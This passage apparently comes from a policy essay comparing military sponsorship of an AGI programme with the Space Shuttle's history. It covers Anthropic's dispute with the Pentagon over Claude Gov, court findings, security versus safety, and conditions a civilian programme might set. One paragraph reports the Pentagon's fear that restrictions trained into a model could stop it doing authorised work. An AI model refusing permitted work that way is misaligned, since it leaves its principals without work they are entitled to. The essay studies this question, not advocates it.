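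Contract terms are also easy to change after a model enters service. The limits in Claude Gov's terms of use were only contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon was using the model. The two sides could have settled their dispute by rewriting a few sentences. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally labelled the company a risk, the Pentagon's negotiator sent Amodei new draft wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

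Trained behaviour is harder to change. Once Anthropic has delivered a Claude model to the Pentagon, it cannot alter the model or shut it down, and must train a new one to replace it. But companies often train new models, whereas NASA flew the Shuttle until 2011 with a wing and payload bay chosen forty years earlier.

An AI model is also harder for a buyer to check than a payload bay, which the Air Force could measure, because nobody can tell from a model's design how it will behave. The appeals court's majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it trains restrictions into Claude, and thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear restrictions that would stop the model from doing authorised work. Lin found that Anthropic had no access to models already in military use. The findings are compatible, because a company without access to those models still decides how to train the next one. The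 Pentagon can test each new version before using it, but tests can cover only some of the situations in which the model will be used.

Some choices in an AI programme would still be hard to reverse. A programme designed around secure buildings, classified data and staff with security clearances could not easily open its work to outside researchers later. The Genesis order requires the platform to meet rules on classification and supply chain security, so those rules could shape its design long before anyone decides what military work, if any, it should do.

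### The case for a defence sponsor

A defence sponsor could make an AGI programme harder to steal from or sabotage. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the Pentagon cleared it to support top-secret work. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before approving it for military use, and Anthropic does not run or supervise those tests. A civilian agency might struggle to pay for comparable protection and independent testing on its own.

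A defence sponsor with lives and secrets at risk can also be a demanding customer. The military was often the more cautious partner on the Shuttle. The NRO had a fly-before-buy policy, and Aldridge insisted on a second launcher.

Security and safety are different, however. Guards and background checks can stop a spy from stealing a model but cannot make the model reliable, and secrecy can keep outside experts from finding its faults. Hegseth's strategy promises technical standards for new secure data centres but also tells officials to remove obstacles to data sharing and rapid use. Amodei says that Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to make autonomous weapons more reliable and that the Pentagon did not accept. The 17 former officials warned that companies might build no safeguards if the Pentagon could punish them for any it disliked. Defence backing would probably improve an AGI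 programme's security, but its effect on safety would depend on whether the sponsor cared more about reliability than early delivery.

### What a civilian programme could ask for

The Shuttle's history suggests what terms a civilian programme should ask for when it takes defence money, though it does not show that the programme should refuse the money. The sponsor could pay the full extra cost of its requirements (s = 1), which would discourage it from asking for things it hardly needs. Where possible, the programme could put military functions in a separate version, without changing the main model's safety tests or release date.

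A civilian AGI programme could also delay requirements until someone has shown the need for them, as Lockheed proposed in 1969 for the orbiter's extra heat protection. It could refuse a bad requirement more easily if its economic case did not count on military use. Congress could write the most important limits on use into law, so that the agency would not have to defend them alone against the department whose support it needed.

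These terms might also drive the sponsor away. If NASA had asked the Air Force for money in 1971, the Air Force could have kept its Titan rockets and withheld its support, and NASA might then have had no Shuttle.
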